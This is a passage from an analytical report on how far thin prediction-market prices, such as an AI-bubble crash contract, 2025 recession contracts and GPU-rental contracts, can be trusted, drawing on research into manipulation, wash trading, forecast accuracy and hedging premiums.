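The size of the stakes is a more serious limitation. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any play-money market in which a 5-point push would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2. In the AI-bubble contract, moves of that size came with a few thousand dollars of trading, which gives other traders more reason to correct a mistake. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that higher stakes could instead make mistakes last longer, because an expensive trade looks more like an informed trader's and costs more to undo. Nobody has tested this in a large market.

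The $2 limit also removed most markets with prices near 0% or 100%, which are expensive to move under Manifold's pricing formula, so the experiment mainly covers prices in the middle of the range. On an exchange with an order book, pushing a crash contract's price up is much cheaper than pushing it down. In the invented order book, spending $500 on Yes shares raises the displayed price from 6% to 9%. Lowering it to 5% by trading requires spending $5,740 on No shares to take all the offers to buy at 5 and 4 cents.

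An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In work published in 1998, Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds disappeared within around 20 minutes. The odds recovered partly because Camerer took his money back out. But horse races also happen every day, so regular bettors probably agree on roughly what the odds should be, and they find out within minutes who was right. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, prices recover faster when traders agree beforehand.

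A contract on a burst AI bubble is more like the Manifold markets on these points. Its traders have no run of similar past events to learn from, they disagree widely, and they may wait months to learn the outcome. But it had some trading on most days, and its traders could see whether Nvidia's shares were falling. A reasonable guess is that the effect of a mistaken trade of a few hundred dollars would fade over days or weeks, and part of it could still be in the price when somebody took a screenshot.

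### Why volume is a poor guide

Volume is the figure that exchanges advertise and that readers are most likely to see next to a price. It measures past trading rather than present depth, and it has at least three other problems.

The first problem is double counting. Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, and the raw records contain entries for both sides of a trade, so adding them all up gives roughly twice the true amount. Qin and Yang put the total traded from November 2022 to April 2026 at $60.9 billion before correcting for this kind of duplication and $28.6 billion after. Mancino and colleagues, who count only one side, got $28.4 billion for January 2024 to March 2026.

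Exchanges also measure trading volume differently. In *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?*, a report for investors, Burch (2026) says that Kalshi counts every contract at its full $1 face value, while Polymarket counts the price paid. If Burch is right about Polymarket, double counting is a better explanation than the use of face values for why Polymarket listed about $2.3 million of trading on the AI-bubble contract when Struct listed $1 million.

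The third problem is wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves, usually through two accounts, to make a market look busy. The trader loses only the fees, and the trades add no new opinion to the price. Burch cites a Columbia University study that put wash trading at about 25% of Polymarket's past volume, with a higher share in sports markets.

Qin and Yang found almost no fake trading. They searched for groups of up to five accounts that traded with one another in a closed loop within a month, and in every subject the median share of such trading was zero. The two results could both be right, because a median of zero means that at least half the contracts had no detectable loops, and a quarter of all volume could still be fake if it was concentrated in a minority of contracts. Qin and Yang also warn that nobody has checked their method against known cases. The small amount they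 detected fell when Polymarket introduced fees in early 2026, as one would expect if fees make it costly to trade with oneself.

Neither estimate can be applied to a single contract, because a crash contract with $1 million of volume might have no wash trading or a great deal. The order book is more useful for judging a price, because anyone can test a standing offer by accepting it. But it is also incomplete. Hassoun notes in a doctoral thesis on forecasting that the visible orders in a thin market reflect only some traders' beliefs, and that moderate beliefs often go unobserved.

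### What a handful of beliefs average to

Even when traders are sensible and honest, the market price may not equal their average belief. Under Manski's assumptions, a 6-cent price is consistent with an average belief anywhere from about 0.4% to 11.6%, whereas in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz are more realistic about how people bet, but their model leaves open whose beliefs go into the average. Suppose that out of everyone who might trade, 80% put the chance of a crash at 2% and the other 20% put it at 22%. The average is 6%. If 100 of these people trade, chosen at random and equally rich, the price will usually be between 4.4 and 7.6 cents. If only five trade, these are the possible prices:

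| Traders out of five who think 22% | Resulting price | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2¢ | 33% |
| One | 6¢ | 41% |
| Two | 10¢ | 20% |
| Three or more | 14¢ or higher | 6% |

With five traders, the price is right on average but often far off. A 2-cent price in this market would mean only that nobody from the worried fifth had traded. Across many thin contracts, such chance absences would make some of the cheapest shares too cheap, which works against the favourite-longshot bias. That may be one reason why thin contracts have not shown a larger bias than deep ones.

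Real traders choose which contracts to trade. People who worry about a crash are more likely to look for a crash contract, while those who think the idea is silly may never see it. The price would then be too high even if everyone who traded did so sensibly. It can also be too low if one wealthy sceptic decides that No shares are a good buy at 94 cents.

The gap between the price and the average belief also matters less if most traders know very little. In Gómez-Cram's study, about 3% of traders account for most of the useful price movement. If that is right, an accurate price should often differ from what the average trader thinks. Manski's range matters for measuring what traders believe, but a reader who wants to know whether AI stocks will crash has more reason to ask whether any of the few good traders had looked at the contract, and whether the possible profit was large enough to make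 them act.

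## The 2025 US recession contract and Kalshi's inflation and interest-rate markets

The settled contracts most similar to the AI-bubble contract are two on a US recession in 2025, one on Kalshi and one on Polymarket. Both concerned a rare economic downturn and had a deadline months away. They also attracted more money. Orrery's *US recession in 2025?* reports that Polymarket's version reached a volume of $11.7 million before it settled as No, about five times the AI-bubble contract's volume by late August 2026. Economists published their own recession estimates throughout the year, so the prices can be compared with expert opinion.

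### The rules on the two exchanges

Kalshi's contract paid if US gross domestic product (GDP) shrank for two quarters in a row in 2024 or 2025, according to Kalshi's *Recession this year?*. Polymarket's contract, whose rules appear in Accrue's *US recession in 2025?*, would pay if either GDP shrank for two quarters in a row or the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private body that dates US recessions, announced by 31 December that one had occurred in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Chances of a recession shrink significantly, per Polymarket* (2025) incorrectly reported that both conditions were required.

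The two contracts traded at very similar prices. The economics blog Econbrowser, in *"Recession" Odds* (2025), questioned whether people trading between the exchanges understood that the rules differed. Polymarket's Yes share paid whenever Kalshi's did, and also if the NBER announced a recession, so it should have cost at least as much. But this extra route to a payout was probably worth little, because the NBER usually waits a long time to announce a recession. It took a year to announce the one that began in December 2007.

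On 30 April 2025 the recession contracts reached record highs of 74 cents on Kalshi and 72 cents on Polymarket, although Kalshi's price should have been no higher than Polymarket's. If both prices were available at once, a trader could have bought No on Kalshi and Yes on Polymarket for a total of 98 cents and been sure of getting at least $1. But Kalshi's fee would have taken about 1.3 cents of the 2-cent guaranteed profit, and US residents weren't allowed to use Polymarket.

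Two quarters of negative growth can also count as a recession on Kalshi when experts see none. Econbrowser's *Recession in Germany?* (2026) reports that Kalshi treats the question of a German recession as settled under this rule, although the German government's economic advisers and two research organisations that date recessions have not declared one.

### The price through the tariff shock

In January 2025 prediction markets put the chance of a US recession that year at 22%, according to *How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?* on the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day. After President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, the price rose to 69 cents. It fell to 54 after he paused many of the tariffs on 9 April, as Econbrowser's *The Recession Start Predicted (Post-Pause)* records. Crowdfund Insider's *Polymarket Still Shows Recession Risk at 60%* reported that the price on Polymarket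 briefly dropped below 50 cents but was back at 60 the next day.

Polymarket's price peaked on 30 April, when the government announced that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter. Economists had expected growth of 0.4%. The price reached 72 cents in early trading on the news and fell to 62 by late evening, according to Benzinga's *Recession Odds Reach All-Time High After Negative Q1 GDP Numbers*.

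One more negative quarter would now be enough for Yes to pay, so a jump in the price made sense. But this contraction was a weaker sign of recession than a fall in consumer spending would have been. Companies had rushed to import goods before the tariffs took effect, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Imports were likely to fall once the rush ended, which would raise measured growth in the second quarter.

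In mid-May, after the United States and China agreed a trade truce, Polymarket's recession contract was priced at 39 cents, according to Benzinga's *Recession Odds Slip Below 40% On Crypto Betting Marketplace*. By 19 July the price was 18 cents. Two days earlier, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta model had estimated second-quarter growth at 2.4% (investingLive's *The Atlanta Fed GDPNow forecast for Q2 growth dips to 2.4%*). With growth in the second quarter, the contract's GDP condition could be met only if GDP fell in both remaining quarters.

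The final volume of $11.7 million overstates how much had been traded when the price peaked. Traders had exchanged only about $4 million by 30 April, and more than half of the final volume came after mid-May, when the price was falling. The amount available to trade at any moment was much smaller. Block Scholes' *A US Recession through the lens of Polymarket* (2025), an analysis by a crypto research firm, found that liquidity in many of Polymarket's recession and interest-rate contracts was often close to $1,000.

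Prices on ForecastTrader, a smaller exchange run by the brokerage Interactive Brokers, were inconsistent with each other. *Forecast Contract Opportunity* (Torres, 2025) described two contracts there on 21 March. One was priced at a 73% chance of a recession by the end of June. Such a recession required the economy to shrink in the first quarter, yet buyers were offering 62 cents for a contract that paid if first-quarter growth was positive. Someone could have bet against the recession for 27 cents and against first-quarter growth for 38 cents. At least one of the bets was certain to win, so they would have paid 65 cents for at least $1.

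### What economists expected on the same dates

EconomicGreenfield (2025), a blog, reports the Wall Street Journal's January and April surveys of economists, and InvestmentNews' *Is tariff impact on inflation, recession risk overplayed?* (2025) reports the Journal's July survey. Reuters (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *Economists Say Trade War Makes US Recession Almost a Coin Flip* (2025) report two more surveys from April. The May estimate is Goldman Sachs's, reported in Reuters' *Brokerages dial down US recession forecasts amid tariff optimism* (2025). Kalshi's prices for 7 and 14 April come from Fidelity's *A US Recession In 2025?*.

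| Date in 2025 | Price of a Yes share | Economists' estimate for the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| January | 22¢ | 22% (Wall Street Journal) |
| 4–8 April | 66¢ on Kalshi | 45% (Wall Street Journal) |
| 14–17 April | 56¢ on Kalshi | 45% (Reuters) |
| 25–30 April | up to 74¢ on Kalshi | 45% (Bloomberg, before the GDP figure) |
| Mid-May | 39¢ on Polymarket | 35% (Goldman Sachs) |
| Mid-July | 18¢ on Polymarket | 33% (Wall Street Journal) |

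Traders and economists agreed in January, but in April traders were much more pessimistic. The economists' twelve-month forecasts ran into 2026 while the contracts covered only 2025, so the economists' figure should have been higher, as it was in July. The two-quarter rule may explain part of the gap, because it would count even a tiny dip caused by imports, which some economists would not call a recession.

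Economists' recession estimates also varied widely, from 1% to 99% in the Wall Street Journal's April survey. In early April, JPMorgan put the probability at 60%, Goldman at 45% and HSBC at 40% (Banerjee and Chakravarty, *Goldman Sachs raises odds of US recession to 45%*, 2025). Goldman raised its estimate to 65% on 9 April, minutes before Trump announced the tariff pause (note quoted in Calculated Risk, *Trump Drops Tariffs to 10%*, 2025). It returned to its earlier forecast less than an hour after the announcement (Washington Examiner, *Goldman Sachs walks back recession prediction after Trump pauses tariffs*, 2025). Goldman's estimate had moved about as far as the market price.

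A better match for the contract's terms comes from the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), which asked 36 forecasters for the chance that GDP would shrink in each quarter. Their averages were 37% for the second quarter, 36% for the third and 34% for the fourth. Since the first quarter was already negative, the contract would pay if the second was too, or if the third and fourth both were. If the quarters were unrelated, that would make the total chance

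0.37 + 0.63 × 0.361 × 0.339 = 0.45

Bad quarters tend to follow one another, so the true combined figure could be somewhat different. The forecasters probably answered in early May, before the China truce, when Kalshi's Yes share cost 62 cents. The price therefore seems to have been well above what professional forecasters would have paid, even under the contract's own definition.

The gap was smaller the following year. In March 2026, after the outbreak of war, contracts on a recession in 2026 were priced at about 32 cents, while Goldman estimated the probability at 25%, according to Econbrowser's *Betting on Recession 2026*.

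### Why a 72-cent price can be right and still pay nothing

The recession contract's peak price may have been fair, as may the 72-cent price of Kalshi's S&P 500 contract. Picking out the highest price afterwards makes the market look worse than it was. Suppose a contract starts at 22 cents, is fairly priced at every moment and moves in small steps. Its chance of ever reaching 72 cents is 22/72, or 31%, because its later price must average 22 cents. Of the contracts that reach 72 cents, 28% go on to fail. So about 9% of such contracts would reach 72 cents and pay nothing, even though their prices were always fair.

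The outcome is still slight evidence for the economists' estimate. If the true chance of a recession was 45%, a No result had a 55% probability, about twice the 28% implied by the market's peak. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the economists' estimate about a two-thirds chance of being the right one.

The other recession forecasts from January 2025 add little evidence. Markets put the chance of a recession at 48% in China, 80% in Britain and 91% in Germany. With the 22% for the United States, that implied an average of 2.4 recessions, but only Germany had one, on a technicality. If the forecasts were right and the four countries' recessions were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of one recession or none. The countries all trade with one another, so an even larger miss would not be very surprising.

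### The Federal Reserve study of Kalshi

Inflation figures and interest-rate decisions come out often enough to test Kalshi's prices properly. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) uses Kalshi's trade records to compare its prices for announcements since 2022 with surveys and with futures, which are contracts large investors use to bet on interest rates.

Kalshi lists a series of contracts for each announcement, which together give a probability for every outcome. In July 2025, for example, a contract on the Federal Reserve's interest rate being above 4.00% after its December meeting cost 40 cents, and one on it being above 4.25% cost 22. The difference implies an 18% chance that the top of the Fed's target range would be 4.25%. From the full set of probabilities, Diercks and colleagues took the mean and the median as forecasts. These are the average errors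 on the day of the announcement, in percentage points:

| Forecast | Standard benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Fed's interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The first three rows compare Kalshi with Bloomberg's survey of economists, and the last compares it with futures. Kalshi did better on inflation, but the difference between 0.081 and 0.063 is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Because the government publishes inflation to the nearest tenth of a point, the difference is equivalent to Kalshi being closer by one tenth in about one month out of six. Kalshi was not significantly worse on any measure.

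Kalshi's perfect score on interest rates is less impressive than it looks, because it differs from the futures record at only one meeting. In September 2024, cuts of a quarter-point and a half-point both seemed possible, and Kalshi's traders favoured the half-point cut that followed. Futures give only an average, which falls between the two possible cuts and so can't match either. Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi's own average had the same typical error as futures. At 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi was about as accurate as the professionals in a New York Fed survey.

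Kalshi therefore matches good forecasts of ordinary economic news, but these error figures can hide a large mistake about an unlikely outcome. Suppose prices imply a 6% chance that inflation will be 0.3 points above the expected figure, when the true chance is 2%. The price of that outcome would be three times what it should be, but the mean forecast would be too high by only 0.012 points, and the median would probably not change at all.

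### Unlikely outcomes in the Kalshi data

Diercks and colleagues warn that contracts on extreme outcomes often have little trading, which makes their prices stale and noisy. For some extreme interest rates, only one or two shares traded in total, compared with more than a million for contracts closer to the expected rate. When a contract had no trades on a given day, Diercks and colleagues reused its last price. They also worked outwards from the most likely outcome so that an old price for an extreme outcome could not distort the rest.

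They then tried the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell instead of the last trade price. The forecasts became less reliable, probably because spreads on extreme outcomes were sometimes very wide. The same problem could affect the midpoint that Polymarket displays for a thinly traded crash contract.

Kalshi's prices for 2025 implied much higher probabilities of inflation above 4% and a fall in GDP over the year than a survey of professional forecasters did. Diercks and colleagues suggest that traders may have been paying extra to avoid risk, or that small investors had different views. The gap on GDP later closed, but the one on inflation remained. Inflation was 2.7% and GDP grew, so buyers who held either contract to the end would have lost money. However, two outcomes from a single year are very little evidence about whether the prices were reliable.

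In a broader check, Diercks and colleagues calculated, for every announcement, how much probability Kalshi's prices had put on results at or below the actual figure. If prices are calibrated, that probability should be below 10% in a tenth of cases, below 20% in a fifth, and so on. Prices for core inflation and interest rates passed this test. Those for headline inflation and unemployment were borderline failures, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.06, mostly because low results came up slightly more often than prices implied. Traders had somewhat overpriced high inflation and high unemployment, and a similar tendency would make a crash contract too expensive.

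A few dozen monthly announcements are still too few to check prices as low as 6 cents.

One Polymarket contract from April 2025 looks more like a crash contract. It paid if the Fed cut interest rates by the equivalent of eight or more quarter-points during the year. Block Scholes found it priced at 10 cents when futures implied a chance of about zero, and the Fed ended up making the equivalent of three cuts. But the futures figure was not a fair benchmark, because its calculation assumed quarter-point moves. If it allowed only one move at each of the six remaining meetings, eight cuts were impossible. An emergency could have brought larger or extra cuts, and a separate Polymarket contract put the chance of an emergency cut at 26%. Ten cents may still have been too high, but the futures can't be used to measure by how much.

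Comparing two exchanges doesn't solve this problem either. Dune found that Kalshi's and Polymarket's average forecasts of the number of rate cuts stayed close over 347 trading days. The averages can be close even if both exchanges overprice the same extreme outcome, and traders on one exchange can copy the other.

### Tests from 2026

Later work suggests that Kalshi is mainly useful for measuring uncertainty, since its central forecast is usually close to economists' forecasts. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) compares Kalshi's inflation contracts with a Reuters survey. After inflation surprised forecasters, Kalshi's average forecast did not move consistently above or below the next survey's forecast. But its probabilities spread over a wider range of outcomes after large surprises, and prices for contracts on high inflation rose after inflation was unexpectedly high.

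This reaction is sensible, and a survey that collects a single number would miss it. But the reaction does not show that the new prices for high inflation were accurate. A contract could rise from 4 cents to 8 after bad news when its true chance had risen from 1% to 2%.

*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) compares the prices of Polymarket's inflation contracts with official figures and a daily estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The data cover 76 contracts and about 151,000 trades, but only 13 months of inflation figures. The paper also fits a bell curve to the prices, which is a reasonable way to get one forecast from many contracts. However, the shape of the curve then determines the estimated chance of an extreme result, regardless of what traders paid for contracts on that result.

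### How much carries over to a crash

Kalshi's inflation and interest-rate contracts have four advantages that help explain their accuracy. The recession contracts had some of them.

| Advantage | Inflation and interest rates | Recession in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar events recur often | Yes, every month or eight times a year | No, although a new GDP figure comes out every quarter |
| Traders learn the result within weeks | Usually | No, although each GDP figure answered part of the question |
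| Experts trade | Yes | Probably some |
| Other sources offer a check | Yes, surveys and established financial markets | Partly, through surveys and growth models |

When results come often, traders learn which methods work, and those who keep getting it wrong lose money. A trader who overestimates inflation every month will notice within a year, but one who overestimates the chance of a recession can do so for a decade, and a single recession may then seem to prove them right.

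Traders also have more reason to correct a price when the contract settles soon. In early May 2025, a trader who trusted the professional forecasters could have paid about 38 cents on Kalshi for a No contract they thought was worth about 55. The expected return was high, but they might have had to wait until January for the money, and a single bad GDP figure in July could have wiped out the bet. They also couldn't spread the risk over twelve similar bets, as an inflation trader can in a year.

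Professional firms such as Susquehanna post offers on Kalshi, but it is unknown how much of the recession trading came from experts. Low position limits may have discouraged experts from trading. Kalshi's terms for recession contracts set a maximum position of $25,000 per member, so an expert who could hold 25,000 shares would have made only about $5,000 from a 20-cent pricing error. Diercks and colleagues report that the exchange's largest limit has since reached $7 million.

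Outsiders could break the recession contracts' question into parts, which was the contracts' best feature. They can still do this with the 2026 version, which cost 7 cents in late August 2026, according to Robinhood's *Recession this year?*. Suppose the second quarter had shown growth and forecasters gave each of the last two quarters a 15% chance of being negative. The chance of two negative quarters would then be about 2% if the quarters were independent and 15% if they always went together. This range is wide, but it contains the 7% implied by the price, and a trader who has studied past recessions could narrow it.

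The AI-bubble contract is worse on most of these points, but its traders can see share prices every day, whereas recession traders waited three months for each GDP figure. It would be easy to spot a contract price that didn't respond to a fall in Nvidia's shares, but much harder to tell whether a price of 6 cents was right before the fall began.

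## Hedging demand in crash insurance and GPU-rental contracts

Even if every trader knew the real chance of a crash, a crash contract could cost more than that chance implies. A hedger buys the contract to offset a loss elsewhere and will accept losing money on it on average, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. Diercks and colleagues suggested a similar reason for the high price of some Kalshi inflation contracts. The effect should be larger for a burst AI bubble because it would make many shareholders poorer at once.

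### Why a dollar is worth more after a crash

Someone who has just lost a third of their savings has more use for an extra dollar than they had before. Let p be the real chance of a crash, and let m be how much more a dollar is worth to the buyer after a crash than without one. A buyer who pays c for a Yes share gains 1 − c with probability p, and each dollar of that gain counts m times. With probability 1 − p they lose c. They break even when

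p × m × (1 − c) = (1 − p) × c

Solving for c gives

price = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If m is 1, the price equals the real chance. Under logarithmic utility, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assumed, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to one divided by the person's wealth. A person who loses 30% of their wealth therefore has an m of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. That would happen to someone with 60% of their wealth in AI shares if those shares halved. With a real chance of 4%, the price is

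0.0571 / (0.0571 + 0.96) = 0.056, or about 5.6 cents

Economists call 5.6% the risk-neutral probability, which is the probability the price implies if we ignore what traders pay to avoid risk. The buyer pays 5.6 cents for a share that returns 4 cents on average, and considers that price fair despite the expected loss of 29%.

People who dislike risk more than this would pay more. Economists measure how much someone dislikes risk with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. In the example, m is 1/0.7 raised to the power of that number.

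| Wealth lost in a crash | Relative risk aversion | m | Price if the real chance is 4% | Real chance if the price is 6¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.11 | 4.4¢ | 5.4% |
| 10% | 3 | 1.37 | 5.4¢ | 4.4% |
| 30% | 1 | 1.43 | 5.6¢ | 4.3% |
| 30% | 3 | 2.92 | 10.8¢ | 2.1% |
| 30% | 5 | 5.95 | 19.9¢ | 1.1% |

Which row applies depends on who trades. Someone who keeps their savings in cash loses nothing in a crash, so their m is close to 1 and they will sell Yes shares at 5.6 cents if they think the chance is 4%. With enough such sellers, the price falls back to 4 cents. But a premium can also exist without hedgers, because a No holder who owns technology shares would lose 94 cents per contract in the same month that their portfolio collapsed, and may want extra compensation for that risk.

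The formula applies to a small purchase. Each share a hedger buys leaves them less poor after a crash, so their m falls and they will pay less for the next share.

### What investors have paid for stock-market insurance

The best evidence on the size of the premium comes from put options on share indices. A put pays its owner if the index ends below a fixed level, and pays more the further the index falls. In *Understanding Index Option Returns*, Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2009) studied one-month puts tied to the S&P 500 from August 1987 to June 2005. Buyers lost an average of 57% of the purchase price on puts that paid only if the index fell by more than 6%, and 30% on puts that paid after any fall.

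A buyer of the first kind got back 43 cents per dollar spent. If a 6-cent Yes share were equally overpriced, its real chance of paying out would be 2.6%.

Part of that loss came from rising share prices rather than fear of crashes, since anything that gains when shares fall tends to lose money when they rise. The rest may be chance. Broadie and colleagues found that the average loss on crash puts did not differ significantly from what a standard pricing model without crashes would produce, because the returns vary so much. Most crash puts expire worthless and a few pay many times their cost, so the average depends on a handful of months. For example, an event with a 2% chance each month should happen about four times in 215 months, the length of their sample. There is about a one-in-five chance that it happens at most twice, and anyone who insured against it would then seem to have overpaid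 badly.

Economists have argued for decades about what explains the losses. One explanation is that risk-averse buyers knew the odds and paid extra for protection, as in the formula. Another is that they were insuring against something worse than anything in the sample. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, used a century of international data to estimate a yearly chance of 1.5% to 2% that a country's output per person falls by 15% or more. The United States has had few such disasters, so American put buyers could have paid a fair price and still lost money for a generation. But Backus, Chernov and Martin (2011), in *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options*, found that option prices implied smaller chances of extreme outcomes than the international data did, so option traders were apparently less worried about disasters than Barro's figures would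 justify.

Some researchers think the puts were too expensive. In *Why Are Put Options So Expensive?*, Bondarenko (2014) found that no model in a broad class could explain the prices, even after allowing for crashes missing from the data and for investors' mistaken beliefs. Gârleanu, Pedersen and Poteshman (2009) offered a reason in *Demand-Based Option Pricing*. Dealers who sell puts can't fully protect themselves against a sudden fall, so they charge more when customers want more protection. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2023) found support for this kind of explanation in *Risk Preferences Implied by Synthetic Options*. They used almost a century of data to estimate the returns on synthetic puts, which imitate real ones by trading shares. After allowing for the rise in share prices, the synthetic puts did not lose heavily, as listed puts did, and the losses on listed puts had shrunk over time.

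How to read a 6-cent price depends on why the puts looked expensive. If the only reason was that disasters were missing from the sample, a crash price needs no correction. If buyers were paying for safety, the price overstates the probability, perhaps by a third. If the premium came from a shortage of sellers, it could be larger still in a new market, where few people are willing to tie up 94 cents to earn 6. The dispute isn't settled, and a put that pays after a 6% fall in a month is only a rough guide to a contract that requires Nvidia to lose half its value.

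### Whether hedgers could have set the AI-bubble price

Insuring a $100,000 loss takes 100,000 Yes shares, which would cost $6,000 at 6 cents each. This modest hedge would cover someone whose $200,000 of stock lost half its value. But in mid-June only about 85,000 Yes shares existed, and the standing offers on both sides totaled about $15,000. Buyers of the matching No shares would also have to put up $94,000. In the invented order book, a hedger who bought every Yes share on offer would get 7,750 shares for $695 and push the price to 13 cents.

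So companies and wealthy investors can't have been using this contract to protect themselves on any significant scale. Small hedgers could have, since insuring $5,000 costs only $300, and purchases of that size were enough to move the price. One worried shareholder buying quickly could have caused the unexplained jump from 17 to 29 cents in May, though nothing is known about who bought.

The contract is also poor insurance. By 12 November, Nvidia's shares were 30% below their record, so an investor who had held $333,000 of them at the peak was down $100,000. The contract's conditions were still unmet, so the investor could only have sold their Yes shares at whatever price another trader would pay. A put would have gained value as Nvidia's stock fell.

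Even professional hedges can give little protection. Armani (2026) reports in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, the Dune analysis of the July slump, that the trading firm Jane Street told employees it had lost $15 billion that month. Its short-dated puts had helped little because the fall was spread over several weeks. A hedger whose contract ends on 31 December takes a similar timing risk.

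The No side is a more plausible source of a premium. Many people who trade a contract about AI stocks probably own some, and those who bought No at 94 cents were adding to a bet they already had. For someone with logarithmic utility who would lose 10% to 30% of their wealth in a crash, a Yes price of 6 cents corresponds to a real chance of 4.3% to 5.4%. That correction is reasonable, but a correction down to 1% would require traders who had most of their money in AI shares and strongly disliked risk, and such people would be unlikely to buy No.

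### The risk that the exchange does not pay

A Yes share is worth less to a buyer who doubts that the exchange would pay promptly in a crash. Suppose s is the chance that it pays a winning Yes share, and that it always pays No holders if there is no crash. The price becomes

pms / (pms + 1 − p)

With a 4% chance of a crash and an m of 1.43, a buyer who is 90% sure of being paid would offer 5.1 cents instead of 5.6. A buyer who is 70% sure would offer 4 cents, so the doubt would cancel the hedging premium. Doubt about payment lowers the price only if nonpayment is more likely in a crash. If the exchange were just as likely to fail in a boom, holders of No contracts would face the same risk and the price would not change.

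The crypto exchange FTX, which had used its customers' deposits for other purposes, collapsed in November 2022 during a slump in crypto prices. Its customers waited more than two years for the first repayments. Polymarket's design avoids the worst version of this problem because it collects the full dollar behind each pair of shares before anyone knows the outcome. But on the international platform, that dollar is a cryptocurrency. USDC, the dollar-linked currency Polymarket has long used, fell to about 88 cents in March 2023 after the failure of a bank that held part of its reserves. It recovered within days, but a hedger who needed the money that weekend could have taken a loss.

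The 2025 recession contracts may show how much the risk of not being paid lowers prices. A discount for that risk would help explain why Polymarket's contract peaked 2 cents below Kalshi's despite having slightly more generous rules, though fees and the ban on US users also made it hard for traders to close the gap.

### GPU rents and the companies exposed to them

Hedgers push prices away from the real odds, but they can also make a market more accurate because the chance to profit from trading against them, as against people who trade for excitement, attracts informed traders. Contracts on the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, are a good place to look for this effect because many companies have a reason to hedge. AI developers that rent chips lose money when rents rise, and cloud companies that own chips lose money when rents fall. Since these companies would hedge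 in opposite directions, their demand does not necessarily push the price up or down.

Rents have moved enough to worry both groups. Miami Herald's *Prediction markets are betting against Nvidia's chip prices* reports that the B200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, rented for $6.11 an hour on 30 May 2026 and $4.22 on 21 June, according to an index published by the start-up Ornn. Armani's figures for the same index imply about $7.10 on 20 July and $6.17 on 17 August.

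Kalshi's contracts pay if a chip's rent on Ornn's index is above a stated level on a stated date. Suppose a company will rent 100 B200s for a month, or 73,000 chip-hours, and wants protection if the rent rises from $5 to $7 an hour. Each extra dollar would add $73,000 to its bill. If Kalshi lists contracts at 50-cent steps, the company needs 36,500 Yes shares at each of four levels, or 146,000 in all. The payout would still jump by $36,500 at each level, while the rental bill would rise smoothly.

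Quantcha's *How Prediction Markets Could Defuse the AI Compute Crash*, a post on the software vendor's blog, similarly argues that yes-or-no contracts are useful for reading the market's forecast, but that futures and options suit hedgers much better.

### How much has traded, and how accurately

Kalshi's GPU contracts had a notional volume (counting each share at $1) of $4.4 million through 27 July, according to figures from the data firm Allium in Benzinga's *Kalshi's Nvidia Compute Markets Hit $4.4M* (2026). Polymarket's total was $285,000. By late August, Kalshi's most popular August contract had traded just over $100,000, less than the imaginary company with 100 chips would need.

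Benzinga, which has a data agreement with Kalshi, concludes that the volume of Kalshi's GPU contracts is far too small for a large company to hedge its costs. In June Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for computing capacity that uses roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to the Miami Herald. The total notional volume of Kalshi's GPU contracts equals about three and a half hours of Google's payments under that deal.

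Kalshi has nonetheless tried to attract such companies. In July it began publishing forward curves, which show the GPU rental prices its contracts imply for future dates. Markets Media's *Kalshi offers compute forward curves* describes them as useful reference prices for private deals and says they are accurate because they draw on a crowd. But a curve can't be more reliable than the trades behind it, and Quantcha's founder called the order books "really thin" and had little confidence in the prices.

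Allium checked six completed weekly markets on the B200. Two days before settlement, Kalshi's forecasts were typically 10% away from the final rent but within 2.2% of the current one. Forecasts so close to the current rent could hardly have done much better or worse than assuming no change. If rents are unpredictable over two days, assuming no change is the right forecast, even with a 10% error. There is no sign in these results that hedgers or anyone else had brought useful information to the market, but six weeks are too few to rule it out.

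One of Polymarket's GPU contracts resembles a crash contract. In mid-August traders gave the B200's rent a 5% chance of ending 2026 below $3.50 an hour, a fall of just over 40%, and the figure had never exceeded 13%. The 5% looks low, if anything, even though chip owners' demand for a hedge should push the price up. If rents have no trend and typically move by 20% in a month, about half as much as the B200's did between late May and mid-August, the chance of ending the year below $3.50 would be roughly 9%. This is a crude estimate from one turbulent summer, and traders may have had good reasons to expect rents to stay high. Still, it suggests that the price of an unlikely outcome in a thin market can be too low as well as too high.

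One of the AI-bubble contract's six conditions is an H100 rent of $1.00 or less. In August, Kalshi's prices implied a rent of about $2.75, which would have had to fall by about 64% to meet that condition. Kalshi uses Ornn's index and the AI-bubble contract uses SiliconData's, but a difference between the indexes is unlikely to matter much when the gap is so large.

Armani found even less trading in contracts on whether AI spending pays off. Across both exchanges, people had traded $230 million on what companies would be worth, but only $124,000 on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and profit margin and Broadcom's AI revenue.

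### CME's planned futures

Futures would suit companies better. CME Group (2026), which runs the largest US futures exchanges, announced on 11 August that it planned to launch H100 and B200 rental futures on 5 October, subject to regulatory review. Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, about a month's use of one chip, and settles in cash against SiliconData's index. Monthly contracts extend up to three years ahead (CME Group, *The new currency for the AI economy*). The company with 100 B200s would buy 100 contracts, and each $1 rise in the index would pay it $73,000.

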